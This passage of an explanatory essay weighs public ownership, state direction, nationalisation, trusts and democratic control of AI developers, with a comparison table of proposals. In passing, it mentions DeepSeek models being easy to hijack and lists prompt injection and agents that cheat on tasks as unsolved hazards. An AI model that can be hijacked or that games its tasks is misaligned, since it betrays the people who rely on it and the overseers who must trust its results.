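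Abu Dhabi's government wanted to compete. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023, after training it on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 chips, and promoted its first place on a leaderboard of open models. The institute published only a sample of the web text it used. The desire for prestige and the hope of building a new industry can lead a state to pursue rankings as hard as a company does, though later Falcon models have mostly been much smaller.

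Singapore's government-funded SEA-LION project took a cheaper route. It adapts models from other developers, including Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Apertus, to Southeast Asian languages. A public body that releases an adapted model therefore inherits most of the model's hazards from the original developer. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the project chose Apertus partly because researchers can see exactly what data went into it. They can't check this for most other base models.

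### Private developers under state direction in China

Most of China's leading developers are private, but the state can direct them without owning them. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, and the chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values". A government plan of August 2025 sets targets of 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

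The two policies affect risk in opposite directions, because an assessment before release can catch faults, while an adoption target exposes more people to any that remain. Officials also have industrial aims, which can slow a developer for reasons unrelated to safety. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical failures then delayed the model.

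State direction hasn't stopped Chinese companies from competing fiercely with one another. It has been most effective on the issues the government cares about most. In the American tests, DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives but were easy to hijack. The same officials could make resistance to hijacking a condition of approval without buying any shares in the companies.

### Armed forces and lower safety thresholds

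Armed forces are the public bodies most likely to deliberately seek dangerous capabilities. They also decide how reliable a system must be before they use it. In engineering, a risk threshold is the highest chance of failure that people will accept. For airliners, regulators commonly require that any fault that would destroy the aircraft occur less than once per billion flight hours.

Khlaaf and Myers West argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025) that governments have long held defence systems to thresholds derived from Cold War studies of nuclear risk, but have agreed on none for AI. They argued that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have offered vague tests and warnings about an arms race instead, which makes it easier to put unreliable models into military use. They mainly blamed the people promoting the technology rather than the state.

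But a supplier can lower the threshold only if the buyer agrees, and the buyer may want it lowered. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 described moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The next month Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in response the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Here the private company wanted stricter limits than the public body did. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, so Anthropic's refusal had less effect than it would have had without a rival.

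Armies also have a strong reason to want reliable weapons, because faulty ones kill their own side. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Pentagon requires testing and senior review of autonomous weapons, so low thresholds are a policy it can change. The incentive is weaker when the victims are foreign civilians, who can rarely sue. Secrecy can also hide the harm, as it hid the software flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

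### A public stake of half, or a twentieth

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate in June 2026 to give the American public a stake in the largest AI companies. It would require each company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to issue enough new shares to give a public fund 50% of its stock. The bill's definition of AI services covers only models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Apertus was trained with slightly fewer, so it would not be covered even if it earned money.

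A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose directors. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own shares in an AI company. The directors they chose would be allowed to put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

Half the votes would usually be enough to block a decision but not to pass one. The bill would also require new shares in every class. Taken literally, this requirement would give the fund a second founders' share and a second trust share at Anthropic, which could weaken the company's own trust.

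A single owner with large stakes in every American developer could in theory end the race between them by slowing them all at once, which may be the plan's greatest potential benefit for safety. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies. The American Action Forum, which opposes the plan and worries about such coordination, doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the government's directors have the same goals.

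AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports Sanders's estimate that his proposed fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Paying out 5% a year would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. If a long pause in development cut the AI companies' value by a fifth, the payment would fall by about $200, which would give voters a new reason to oppose the pause.

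Half of whatever a company paid to accident victims would come out of the public's holding, although Sanders says the public can't lose money because it would pay nothing for the shares. If the damage exceeded the company's assets, victims would still not be paid in full, since the bill wouldn't make shareholders liable for the rest.

Sanders's bill has virtually no chance of passing Congress, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The article also notes that Norway's oil fund, one of his models for the bill, limits itself to 10% of any listed company. Smaller stakes have more support. Kalash wrote in July that OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5%. Sanders told AP that such offers were a way to "buy off the public".

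A 5% government stake without votes would share out some of the profit but leave the same people in charge. Kalash favours this kind of stake, held by an independent fund, with no promise of rescue and no exemption from liability or safety rules. These conditions address the government's conflict of interest in regulating a company it partly owns, which grows with the size of the stake. If a safety rule cut a company's value by $100 billion, the government would lose $5 billion with a 5% stake and $50 billion with a 50% stake.

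A government doesn't always need a large stake in a company to control its decisions. Adam Thierer points out in an essay for the R Street Institute that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with a similar share in an AI developer could block an unsafe release or demand a hurried one.

### National laboratories and the nuclear analogy

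*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026 by Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, proposed taking over both companies if investors abandoned them. Research would move to national laboratories under Congress, and regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. The new owners could stop training ever-larger models to impress investors and limit training to what benefits the public.

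Investors have not abandoned Anthropic, and three months later they valued it at about $2 trillion. If they did abandon it, a takeover would remove few rivals. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging two of six developers lowers the chance of disaster only from 83% to 80% when the developers are bitter enemies and know nothing of one another's capabilities. Schneier and Sanders would also cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels and let anyone unhappy with this leave, so the laboratories might lose the people who know most about making models safe.

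A national laboratory may not be fully public, since contractors run nearly all of the US Energy Department's laboratories. Hart and colleagues' concern about gaps in contracts would therefore still apply. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the government's nuclear weapons plant at Rocky Flats in Colorado, pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes there.

Others argue from the dangers of AI rather than from the companies' finances. In The Business Times in May 2026, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett compared AI to nuclear technology, which can power a city or destroy one. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarises their argument that states everywhere control nuclear technology because of this double use, and that perhaps they should control AI too. They also argue that ownership by a few firms will turn into political power, and that the public paid for much of the early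 research.

Khanna replies that a state can fence a reactor and inspect uranium, but AI is code and knowledge that has already spread to millions of laptops. He's right about models that people have already downloaded, but a developer needs thousands of scarce chips in a large building to train the next leading model, and inspectors can find those.

Another problem with the analogy is that governments can control nuclear technology without owning it. Investors own many American reactors, which the government controls through licences and inspectors who can shut a plant. This supports licensing AI developers, whoever owns them.

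Khanna also expects nationalised laboratories to produce AI that may be safer but slower to arrive and less capable. He considers the delay a drawback, though anyone who thinks the race is the main danger would welcome it, at least if foreign rivals slowed down too. He would apply the argument for state control cautiously to the most advanced models, and not to products such as a delivery app with an added chatbot, which can't cause a catastrophe.

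Thierer objects to any public stake. He thinks officials would pick winners, companies would court politicians rather than customers, and the government would gain influence over what people can read and write. He would rely on broad taxes and general rules instead. His example of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and whose reforming chairman concluded that abolishing it was the only way to help passengers. The airlines were private, so this example counts against some kinds of regulation as much as against public ownership. His warning about speech has better support, since Chinese models do repeat official narratives.

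### Trusts, democratic control and socialist objections

A purpose trust takes votes from investors without giving them to the state. It holds shares to serve a stated purpose rather than to enrich anyone, and its trustees must vote accordingly. The founders of Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company, put all its voting shares in such a trust in 2022. Anthropic's trust is a partial version because it chooses only some of the directors. Putting all of a developer's votes in a trust could change the developer's aims, but the developer would still need money and customers, and its rivals could carry on as before.

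Democratic control also differs from state ownership. It means that the people affected by a decision can change it, whoever owns the company. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The participants influenced the model's values, but Anthropic decided what to ask them and could ignore their answers.

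Giving workers and government a formal say in a company may do little for outsiders, as Volkswagen shows. Employees fill half the seats on its supervisory board, and the German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes. Volkswagen still fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, which came to light in 2015. Workers and the state government both gained from car sales, but the people who breathed the fumes had no seats on the board. An AI company's board would need to represent the people the company might harm, many of whom live abroad.

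Some of the oldest objections to nationalisation come from socialists. Engels wrote that a state that takes over industry becomes the national capitalist and its workers remain wage-earners. He argued that state ownership alone is not socialist, since Napoleon and Metternich would otherwise count among socialism's founders for nationalising tobacco. Morozov's objection to inherited designs would also apply to a nationalised OpenAI. A single national laboratory would leave less room for the alternatives he wants cities and cooperatives to try.

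### What each proposal would change

| Proposal | Aims | Number of rivals | Who pays for harm | Who decides | Technical hazards left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% public stake | Profit, safety and workers' welfare | Same | The company, so half falls on the public fund | Public commission and private owners, each able to block | Prompt injection, hacking skill, agents that cheat |
| 5% stake without votes | Same | Same | The company, so 5% falls on the public fund | Same people as now | All of today's |
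| National laboratories | Public benefit, as Congress defines it | At most one or two fewer | Taxpayers, if the law lets victims sue | Congress, officials and contractors | The same, plus whatever remaining rivals build |
| State control of the most advanced models | National security and safety | Fewer at home, same abroad | Taxpayers, if the law lets victims sue | Government | Open models already released, foreign models |
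| Purpose trust | The trust's stated purpose | Same | The company, up to its assets | Trustees | All of today's, perhaps with slower releases |
| Democratic control | Whatever the participants choose | Same | Depends on who owns the company | Users, workers or citizens | All of today's, unless participants reject a product |

These entries are judgements about how each plan would probably work, since nobody has tried any of them on a leading developer. None of the plans would give engineers a way to prevent prompt injection or to train agents reliably not to cheat. A new owner could pay for more research on both problems or withhold agents until someone solved them. The senator's commission would need a private shareholder's vote to order either step, whereas a government in full control could order both immediately. It could order the opposite just as quickly if a general or a finance minister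 wanted the product.
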